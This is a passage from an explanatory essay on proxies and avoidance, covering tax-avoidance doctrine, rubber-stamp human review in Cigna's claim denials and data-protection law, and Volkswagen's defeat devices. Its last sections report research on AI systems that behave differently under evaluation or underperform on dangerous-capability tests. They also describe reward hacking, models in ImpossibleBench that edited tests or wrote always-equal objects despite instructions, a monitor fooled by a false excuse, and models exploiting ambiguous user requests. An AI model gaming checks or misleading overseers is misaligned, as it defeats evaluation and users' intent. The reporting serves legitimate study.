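The complaint is partly justified in the box case, because owners who used POLL between 2018 and 2026 had a High Court judgment in their favour, and councils may now re-examine those years. The risk to American companies is less clearly defined. According to Crowell & Moring's *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS' 10th Circ. Win*, tax examiners began raising economic substance more often while courts and the Treasury had given no clear guidance on when it was relevant.

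But people who buy tax-avoidance schemes generally know that they might fail. POLL's refund clause would otherwise have been pointless. The UK Supreme Court accepted that certainty is valuable, but not that judges must guarantee the success of transactions designed solely to avoid the tax. A rule that applies only to transactions with no other purpose creates very little uncertainty for a family planning an ordinary gift or a shop moving premises.

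Fair notice is a better argument against punishing people than against withholding the benefit. The European judges drew this distinction when they held that repaying an advantage isn't a penalty, and that a penalty would need a clear legal basis. American law is harsher. Proskauer reports that Liberty Global also faced a 40% penalty, in a case where judges disagreed about whether the doctrine applied.

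#### Who makes the law

The 2022 article argues that a judge may refuse a cow subsidy to a man who calls his dog a cow, but not to a rich man who buys a real cow only to get the subsidy, because the rich man has met the statute's requirements. It therefore concludes that the court in *Gregory* erred, and that the Supreme Court should overrule the decision to the extent that it allows such refusals.

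The English cases differ in whether the company really occupied the property. Makro did, because it stored records in its warehouse to save tax, and records are the kind of thing people keep in warehouses. POLL did not if occupation has to be of some use to the occupier, which judges had required long before anyone taxed empty buildings. The decision in *Gregory* is much harder to defend on this basis, because Averill was a company, it received the assets, and Gregory controlled it. Hand had to find the requirement of a business purpose in the idea of a reorganisation, because Congress hadn't put it in the definition.

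POLL also argued that the government had known about box schemes, consulted on them, and chosen only to lengthen the qualifying occupation from six weeks to thirteen. By the earlier arithmetic, that change cuts the saving from about two-thirds to half. If ministers had decided how much avoidance to tolerate, POLL said, judges shouldn't overrule them. Falk answered that what ministers did in 2024 couldn't show what earlier regulations meant, and that ministers had no power to redefine a term in the Act. This seems legally right, but it is less satisfying as an account of who decides, because the people responsible for the policy had looked at the problem and chosen not to ban the scheme.

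The premise has been somewhat weaker in the United States since 2010, when Congress itself enacted the economic substance test, so a judge who applies the test to a transaction within its scope is following the text. Eid's dissent is therefore a textualist argument about the word "relevant".

#### Statutes as bargains

Textualists such as the American law professor John Manning argue that a law may have no single purpose beyond its terms. If one group of legislators wants a strict rule and another wants none, they may settle on a rule with an awkward exception. A judge who narrows the exception to serve "the purpose" then gives the first group something it failed to win.

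The box case partly fits this description. The three months' grace and the six-week minimum are the kind of numbers people bargain over, and the trial judge thought the City had oversimplified the aims of the scheme. There was also evidence, from an earlier case about shell companies, that lower rates bills gave landlords the confidence to refurbish. If so, avoidance might bring some buildings back into use. The Court of Appeal said this was a matter for the legislature.

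Purposivists reply that judges can rule out some readings of a statute without knowing everything it was for. Parliament might have settled on three months or six, but it is hard to imagine a compromise that taxed empty offices and let any owner cancel two-thirds of the tax by leaving a van-load of rubbish inside.

This reply is weaker in *Liberty Global*, where the judges had much less evidence of the law's aim than in the box case. The history and exceptions of the tax in the box case made its aim plain. In *Liberty Global*, Congress chose two starting dates that left a gap. The gap may have been an oversight, and nobody has suggested a good reason to reward companies for using it, but legislators often bargain over starting dates. The reply is weaker still in *Summa*, where Congress had deliberately granted a tax benefit to companies that did nothing.

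### Who has to prove it

Much also depends on who has to supply the evidence. An American taxpayer generally has to show that she is entitled to a deduction, while in Europe the authority that alleges abuse usually has to prove it. In the English demolition case, a High Court judge thought it arguable that the magistrate had wrongly made the landlord prove its leases weren't shams, but the Court of Appeal decided the appeal without settling the point. POLL agreed that its boxes had no other purpose, so no one had to prove it. A more careful promoter would store something worth keeping in the boxes, so that they had another purpose.

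| Test | What must be proved | Who usually has to prove it | Which substitutes survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gregory* | Apart from tax, the steps were what the statute intended | Taxpayer | Steps taken in the course of a real business; perhaps Makro's records |
| Section 7701(o) | A meaningful economic change and a substantial non-tax purpose, if the doctrine is relevant | Taxpayer | Schemes with real economic stakes, and benefits Congress meant to offer; probably neither kind of box |
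| *Ramsay* and *Hurstwood* | The facts, seen as a whole, fit the words read in the light of their purpose | Taxpayer in a tax appeal; council in a claim for unpaid rates | The Barclays pipeline lease and, so far, Makro's records |
| EU abuse of law | The rule's purpose was defeated, and gaining the advantage was the essential aim | Authority | Arrangements with another real explanation; Makro's records are doubtful |
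| Literal reading | Genuine facts meet the written conditions | Claimant for the benefit; whoever alleges a sham must prove that | Gregory's reorganisation, the Duke's deeds and Makro's records; the worthless boxes only if occupation needs no independent benefit |

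## Human sign-off on automated decisions

POLL's boxes failed because they had no use apart from the tax saving. A similar problem arises when a rule lets an organisation automate a decision as long as a person takes part. In many American states, an insurer that refuses to pay for treatment on medical grounds must have a doctor review the claim, and European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone. These rules use a person's approval as the proxy, and the easiest way to supply it is to have someone sign without considering the case.

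Rule-makers expect the person who signs off to add judgment, information or responsibility, but a signature alone provides only a name. Someone with judgment notices when a general rule gives the wrong answer in a particular case. She may also have facts that the software lacks, such as a note in a patient's file. If she could have refused, she can be held responsible for the result.

### Three hundred thousand denials

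In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system that Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had used for more than a decade. The system, PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the procedure on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. According to internal documents and former employees, a denial went like this:

1. The software found a bill whose diagnosis wasn't on the list and marked it for denial.
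2. The claim went to one of Cigna's doctors, known as medical directors, without the patient's file.
3. The doctor approved a batch of denials with an electronic signature. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 took ten seconds.
4. The patient got a letter, signed by the doctor, saying that the treatment wasn't medically necessary.

Without the file, the doctor had no information that the software lacked, and at that speed had no time for judgment. Cigna's monthly scorecards tracked how quickly each doctor cleared these cases.

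Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 of them, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

Former executives said Cigna used to pay many small bills without question because an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per claim, probably less than a proper review would have cost. This is the case in the earlier arithmetic where genuine compliance costs more than the activity is worth. If the courts reject quick signatures, Cigna may therefore pay more of these bills rather than read more files.

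Cigna replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, runs after the patient has been treated, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. The treating doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna also said that the software simply matches codes and uses no algorithms or artificial intelligence.

The 94% figure doesn't settle much, because nobody objects to software approving a claim. Cigna has a better argument about the remaining claims, because a doctor may have little left to decide when the policy covers a vitamin D test only for certain diagnoses and the bill lists none of them.

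Nick van Terheyden's case shows that a doctor's review could still change a decision. A $350 blood test in 2021 confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for it. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read the records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

One case can't show how often PxDx was wrong, and appeals don't show much either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. ProPublica later reported that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about a fifth of refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. But those refusals came from a different process, and patients probably appeal their strongest cases.

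### "Pushes the button"

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, because medical directors used the software and approved the denials.

Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Even if Cigna was entitled to some leeway in interpreting its plans, he wrote, it couldn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allowed only a licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd reasoned that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim couldn't even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision. He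 relied on the ordinary meaning of the words and didn't need to consider whether Cigna had acted in good faith.

At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Cigna disputes them. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

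Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. He also removed Kisting-Leung and two others from the remaining claims, because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx never handled their bills and they offered no evidence in reply. The other patients could argue that they were owed a doctor's decision without having to prove that a doctor would have decided in their favour.

By August 2026, the case had two named plaintiffs, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties are sharing witnesses with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. They asked Drozd to approve a schedule under which the plaintiffs would apply by October 29 to represent a wider class of patients, and Cigna would respond in January 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027.

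### Writing the review into the law

California strengthened its statute while the case was pending. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so under this law it wouldn't matter whether PxDx counts as an algorithm. According to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), the tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision by considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable" and the individual circumstances.

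A doctor who never sees the file would have trouble meeting that description. But an insurer could argue that a patient's history isn't "applicable" to a routine blood test, and the law sets no minimum review time. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

Other states word the requirement differently. Colorado's *HB26-1139* (2026) bars an insurer from denying care solely on an AI system's output without review by a clinician or other qualified professional. Signing denials in batches might satisfy this rule, depending on what counts as a review. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. That law took effect in July 2026, according to the Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping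 Healthcare Human* (2026). A regulator would need the insurer's internal records to find out whether the director followed it.

Texas instead bars the software from making a denial "wholly or partly", according to the American Medical Association. Insurers can still use it for administrative support, which gives them a reason to describe sorting claims as administrative work.

### When a score is the decision

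Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company can make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

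A company can avoid the prohibition on solely automated decisions by involving a person. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes the word "solely" as a long-standing concern. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities warned that a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in some decisions to remove drivers from its platform, partly because Uber hadn't explained what the reviewers were qualified to do.

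Britain's data protection regulator adds that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't show that they assessed the case. Routine agreement alone is weak evidence that reviewers didn't assess cases, because a careful reviewer would also agree with software that was nearly always right.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a different problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), whether a credit score could be a "decision". A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. SCHUFA said it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the status of the score was the main question because neither the automation nor the importance of the loan was in dispute.

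The judges held that producing a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If only the lender's final step counted, the loan applicant, OQ, would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA, which produced the score, wasn't the decision-maker and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

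After this ruling, a score may still count as an automated decision even if a lender's employee signs the refusal. But companies can dispute whether a lender relies "strongly" on the score. SCHUFA responded that its customers generally found the score important but not decisive on its own. A lender could support that claim by adding income and employment to its form, even if its staff never approved anyone with a poor score.

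### New rules in Britain and the EU

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so adding a token signature doesn't change its status. The Act also makes a token signature less useful, because companies may now automate most significant decisions openly, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and ask for human intervention. A company could still avoid these duties by pretending that a person had decided, but it would gain less than it would have under the earlier ban.

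The European Commission proposed a similar relaxation in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers and opposes the change, says the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban on automated decisions. Member states were less supportive, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise dropped the change. By June 2026 the package's two halves had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Negotiators had provisionally agreed on the AI half on May 7, but the Article 22 proposal was in the other half.

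### Hiring in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to screen candidates. They must commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. But the law covers only software that "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decisions, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. An employer is covered if it does one of the following:

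- relies on the software's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment

An employer could therefore say the law doesn't apply because it gives a candidate's score and her interview equal weight, or because it tells recruiters to treat the score as advice, even if they almost always follow it. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and nobody outside the company can easily check that decision.

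For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, but some may have used no software that it covers, and others may have decided that their recruiters' discretion put them outside it. The paper calls this "null compliance" because nobody can tell from a missing audit which explanation is true.

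The city has done little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency that enforces the law. The agency had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 possible cases.

### A human veneer

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "autonomy", which the preamble explains as some independence from human involvement. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could add a "human veneer" by putting a person between the software and its effects. If the software only gives advice that a person can ignore, the firm could argue that the software isn't autonomous and so falls outside the Act. They compare this to American rules on medical devices, under which software that advises clinicians can escape regulation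 if a professional reviews its output.

Adding human sign-off to an automated decision can be considered avoision, a blend of avoidance and evasion, because the person may not make the software any safer. People tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, so the same errors could reach the public.

The argument would probably exclude systems that the Act covers. The Act's definition lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system, and a person can ignore a recommendation. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat software as having some independence if it generates an output by itself, even when a person supplies the input. A firm would struggle to persuade a court that a system stopped being AI because an employee reads the result.

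A firm might have more success with a narrower exception. The Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and lending, but exempts those that don't materially influence the decision, for example because they only prepare a file for someone else to assess. A firm could describe a ranking tool that way even if its staff simply accept the ranking. However, the exception doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, which rules out most software that scores applicants.

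High-risk systems must allow effective human oversight and be designed to help overseers stay alert to the danger of trusting the output too much. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the May deal set a new timetable for the high-risk rules.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

Any of these rules could work if reviewers who look at a case usually caught the software's mistakes, but experiments suggest that they often don't. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made some of its suggestions wrong.

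| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These radiologists examined every image, which is far more than Cigna's doctors reportedly had to do under PxDx.

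Training may not solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half saw recommendations from a language model that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the rest saw only correct ones. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 73% in the group that saw errors and 85% in the other.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were severely biased towards one group, participants followed them about 90% of the time. Under New York's rules, an employer could cite the discretion of people like these as a reason not to audit its software. But the participants weren't choosing real colleagues,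 and might have taken more care if they had been.

Reviewers also depend on the information they receive. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) tested a language model that had a written policy and 300 invented banking cases, each of which it could decide or defer for further review. About 27% of its deferrals came without useful information, such as which facts were missing or why they mattered. Adding fixed rules outside the model cut that share to about 7%, mainly because the rules generated standard explanations for the clearest cases. The model's own explanations did not improve. The 27% figure is imprecise because the model deferred few cases, and the experiment tested only one model, released in 2024.

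Reviewers did better at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared those scores with the ones the software should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

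Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied the same hotline. They calculated that if the county had followed the software alone, it would have investigated reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than reports about white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The smaller gap shows that staff didn't simply follow the software, though it doesn't prove that their decisions were more accurate.

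The hotline staff had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. The score didn't fully reflect this evidence, and the staff had the authority to disagree with the score. This fits a pattern that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

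### Should the law still require a person?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people can't reliably provide the oversight most of them require. Green thinks such policies do more harm than good, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will correct it, then blame that person when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

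Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. An insurer under a similar rule would have to test whether its doctors catch wrongly flagged claims, and a doctor given 1.2 seconds per claim would presumably fail that test.

One reply is that a person can serve purposes other than correcting errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several, such as treating people with dignity, giving someone responsibility for the outcome, and slowing a process that would otherwise go too fast. They agree with Green that adding a person often fails, but recommend that lawmakers state the person's purpose and give her the means to fulfill it. A reviewer meant to explain a decision needs different training and powers from one meant to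 catch mistakes.

The requirement can also be useful when the reviewer does nothing. The patients in California could challenge Cigna's process because their plans and state law entitled them to a doctor's decision. If the rules had allowed software to deny claims, the patients would have had to show that each denial was medically wrong, which few people would do over a $350 blood test. Green's proposal would need to give patients a comparable right. Otherwise, it would depend on regulators to read an insurer's evidence critically, which New York's experience with hiring software suggests they may not do.

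## Software that passes the check without doing what the check stands for

A regulator who doubts a company's paperwork can test the product instead. The result is informative only if the product behaves the same way after the test, and software can make it behave differently. Engineers may program it to do so on purpose, as Volkswagen's did, or a system may learn to do so in training without anyone asking for it.

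### One engine, two sets of instructions

A carmaker could sell a new diesel model only after a sample car passed a laboratory emissions test. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds and instruments measured the exhaust. In Europe the test took just under 20 minutes, covered 11 kilometres and had to take place in a room between 20 and 30°C. *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026), an English judgment discussed below, calls the test a "rough proxy" for normal driving. The test was meant to limit pollution on real roads, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are most dangerous to health in cities.

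Software can easily recognise a test that always follows the same schedule. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen a notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. According to the notice, the cars' software monitored steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running, and barometric pressure. During a test on rollers, for instance, a car speeds up and slows down but nobody turns the steering wheel.

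When the readings matched the test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. Volkswagen told regulators that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Keeping the controls fully on all the time would have had drawbacks. One common method feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine, which cools combustion so that less NOx forms but makes the engine use more fuel and produce more soot.

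About 590,000 vehicles in the United States had the software, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. They met the standard in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much NOx as it allowed, or up to nine times for the models with larger engines.

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed the test on rollers. The researchers did not identify the software that caused the gap, and Volkswagen admitted the cause only after regulators pressed it for an explanation. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies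 and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion for civil claims.

Volkswagen hid the software, so this was evasion. But the low laboratory readings were real, unlike the mannequin passenger in the carpool lane. Both sides in the English litigation agreed that European cars of this period didn't have to meet the emissions limits outside the test. The software would have worked as a substitute if the law had required only a pass, but it was illegal because a separate rule bans "defeat devices".

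### What makes it a defeat device

American regulations define a defeat device as a design element that makes the emissions controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. The definition has exceptions, such as when the device protects the vehicle from damage or when the test substantially includes those conditions. Manufacturers must also disclose such elements when they apply for approval, which Volkswagen had not done.

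The EU definition uses much of the same language. It covers any element of design that senses temperature, speed or another parameter "for the purpose of" changing how the emissions controls work, and that reduces their effectiveness in normal use. It is unclear whether sensing a parameter to adjust the controls is enough, or whether the purpose must be to do better in the test. Almost every modern engine senses temperature to adjust its controls, so under the first reading many ordinary settings would be defeat devices unless an exception applied. Far fewer would be under the second.

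In December 2020, in a case that began with a French criminal investigation, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a defeat device if it detects features of the approval test in order to improve the emission controls' performance and so obtain approval. This applies even if the same improvement sometimes occurs in ordinary driving. The court also held that the exception for protecting the engine covers sudden damage but not gradual clogging or wear. In 2022 it applied the ban on defeat devices to software that kept emissions within the limits only in a certain range of outdoor temperatures, whether or not the software recognised a test.

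English courts can consider EU rulings made after Brexit but don't have to follow them. In July 2026 Cockerill decided the main legal issues in claims by about 1.6 million owners of diesel cars from many manufacturers. The trial examined 20 sample vehicles and roughly 40 alleged devices. About seven of the devices allegedly recognised the test, which would make them similar to Volkswagen's, though nobody claimed that any car contained the same device.

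Both sides took positions with extreme consequences. On the owners' reading, a car would contain a defeat device if it recirculated a fraction of a percentage point less exhaust for a moment at −10°C, so nearly every car of the period would probably have had one. Some of the manufacturers' arguments would have let them do almost anything as long as the car passed the test.

Cockerill held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test, including its boundary, and must be intended to make the controls work better in the test than outside it. She rejected most of the allegations but found two strategies unlawful: a coolant-temperature setting in some Mercedes cars, which an update removed in December 2015, and a fuel-injection setting in some older Peugeots and Citroëns. According to the High Court's summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a wider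 reading would have caught devices in cars from every lead manufacturer. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports that the owners' lawyers called her reading much narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe, and that both sides were considering appeals.

Suppose an engine recirculates less exhaust whenever the air entering it is below 17°C. This never happens in the European test, because the car has to stand in a warm room beforehand. The engineers may have picked 17°C because of the test, or because recirculating cold exhaust leaves deposits in the engine. On Cockerill's reading the reason matters, and most of the evidence of that reason is in the carmaker's files. The wider reading doesn't depend on the reason, but anyone applying it would also have to fault an engineer who had never thought about the test.

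### A definition for AI systems

Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the term to software such as chatbots. On this definition, a system contains a defeat device if it has three elements:

- **Discriminator:** some property of the input that differs between evaluation and ordinary use.
- **Concealed swap:** behaviour that changes with that property, without the system or its operator declaring it.
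- **Gap:** a better score on the evaluation's stated criterion during evaluation than in use.

The third element depends on a distinction between the stated criterion, what an evaluator scores, and the intended criterion, what the evaluator wants to find out. These correspond to a proxy and its purpose. For Volkswagen, the stated criterion was the NOx reading in the laboratory, and the intended one was an accurate picture of the car's emissions. The distinction also lets Ferrara include a model that underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities, because a low score gets the model approved for release.

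The definition excludes a safety filter that openly refuses a suspicious request, because its refusal is not hidden. It also excludes a model that only does worse on unfamiliar questions, since it isn't reacting to signs of an evaluation.

Ferrara chose the legal term partly because it has decades of enforcement behind it, but Ferrara's definition matches the law only loosely. It doesn't require intention, so the 17°C setting could qualify whatever the engineers intended, as long as they hadn't declared it. Two months later, Cockerill made intention essential. Ferrara's definition does require concealment, which is not part of the American or European definition, so a carmaker that announced its device would still need an exception under the law.

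### The model on the leaderboard

Ferrara's leading AI example is a model that Meta submitted in April 2025 to LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Meta's entry, called Llama 4 Maverick Experimental, briefly ranked second. Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick to the public, which ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its submission policy as the site expected. The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and revised the policy.

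The gap is clear, but the other two elements are harder to find. Ferrara locates the discriminator in the routing, because questions from LMArena went to the experimental version and everyone else's went to the released one. But neither model detected anything. Volkswagen sold the cars it had certified, with software that switched between two modes. What Meta did was closer to sending a specially tuned car to the laboratory and selling a different one. That may be just as misleading, but an investigator can expose it simply by checking whether the two products are the same, whereas finding a defeat device requires varying the conditions and watching for a change in behaviour.

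It is also doubtful that Meta concealed the difference. The entry's name included the word "Experimental", and Meta's launch announcement said that the score belonged to an experimental chat version. Many readers would have missed this, and LMArena thought Meta should have been clearer, but Meta didn't hide the difference as Volkswagen did. The case looks more like that of Ford, which imported vans with a back seat and removed it before they reached buyers.

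### Substitutes that nobody installed

Ferrara also argues that a defeat device can emerge from training without an engineer designing it. Several studies have found that leading models can often distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, and sometimes behave differently during evaluations.

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This basic mechanism doesn't require the model to recognise anything. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and three tests decide the score.

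| What the code does | Test (2, 5) | Test (9, 4) | Test (3, 3) | Reward | Untested (7, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the numbers | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Always returns the second number | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Returns 5 for (2, 5), 9 for (9, 4) and otherwise 3 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The first and third programs get the same reward, although the third is useful only for passing the tests. Suppose that in 100 attempts the model writes 20 genuine solutions, 5 look-up tables and 75 failures, and the developer trains it further on whatever passed. Look-up tables then make up 20% of the new training material, up from 5% of the attempts.

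The proportion of look-up tables rises as the task gets harder. If the model finds a real solution only once in 100 attempts but still writes five look-up tables, five of the six programs it learns from are look-up tables. This can happen without anyone intending it or the model planning it, because training rewards any program that passes the check.

Passing a check without doing what it stands for is called reward hacking, and it is older than language models. In 1998 a researcher reported that an evolutionary program for landing aircraft had exploited an error in the simulator. An extremely large force overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero, which earned a perfect score.

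### Tests that no correct program can pass

It is usually hard to tell from a passing score whether a model solved the problem or gamed the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) addressed this by altering the tests for 349 repair tasks from real software projects and 103 programming puzzles so that they contradicted the written description of the task. In the "one-off" version, a test that required 4 might now require 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests required both answers.

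Zhong and colleagues instructed the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. A model that passed had therefore ignored its instructions, so they counted every pass as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles.

The one-off results may have an innocent explanation. A programmer who finds a test that disagrees with the description might think the customer has changed the specification, although these instructions said otherwise. That explanation doesn't work for the conflicting version, because no sensible program gives two different answers to the same question, so the 54% is the better measure of gaming.

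Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, against an explicit instruction. OpenAI's models more often left the tests alone and wrote code to satisfy them. In one case the tests required an error code to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once added a counter so that its function would give a different answer the second time a test called it. These programs are full substitutes because they meet every condition in the tests as written.

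How often models cheated depended heavily on what they could do when they got stuck. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. Strict wording helped much less on the repair tasks, where its rate fell from 66% to 54%. But when Zhong and colleagues let models end a repair task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting version dropped to 9%, and OpenAI's o3 went from 49% to 12%. Much of the cheating apparently happened because models otherwise had to keep submitting answers even after reporting the problem. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less when it had the same option.

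Other models asked to spot the cheating caught 42% to 65% of it on the repair tasks. In one case, Opus 4.1 wrote code to match a faulty test and said it preserved "backward compatibility", and the model monitoring it accepted the explanation.

All these models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The study also measured how trained models behave and didn't trace that behaviour to particular rewards in training.

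### One gold ring

A coding test is at least precise, but a user's instructions can be vague. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told a model to keep as many of its objects as possible while complying with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of them, such as some gold rings. Giving away one ring fits the word "some" but is almost certainly less than the user wanted.

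Llama-3.1-70B, an older Meta model, handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials, or about two-thirds. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the word. In a separate question, both models correctly answered that the user wanted more than one object, so they hadn't misunderstood the request. Other models could answer that question just as well, and they complied with the request. The Qwen models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than one object, and the Qwen models usually gave more when they had more to give.

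A second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", which can mean two things depending on where the brackets go. In a card game, a card earned 10 points if it was diamond-shaped and had a white background or had the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet held a black heart with an H. It first worked out that it had earned 10 points, then looked for another reading, found one and claimed 90.

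To check that models weren't just favoring one way of placing the brackets, Choi and colleagues paired each rule with a copy that reversed the payoffs. Claude exploited the ambiguity more often than any other model, but far from every time. A tax version gave similar results, though they are harder to interpret because many models thought the government would prefer them to pay less, and some cited the theory that high rates can reduce revenue.

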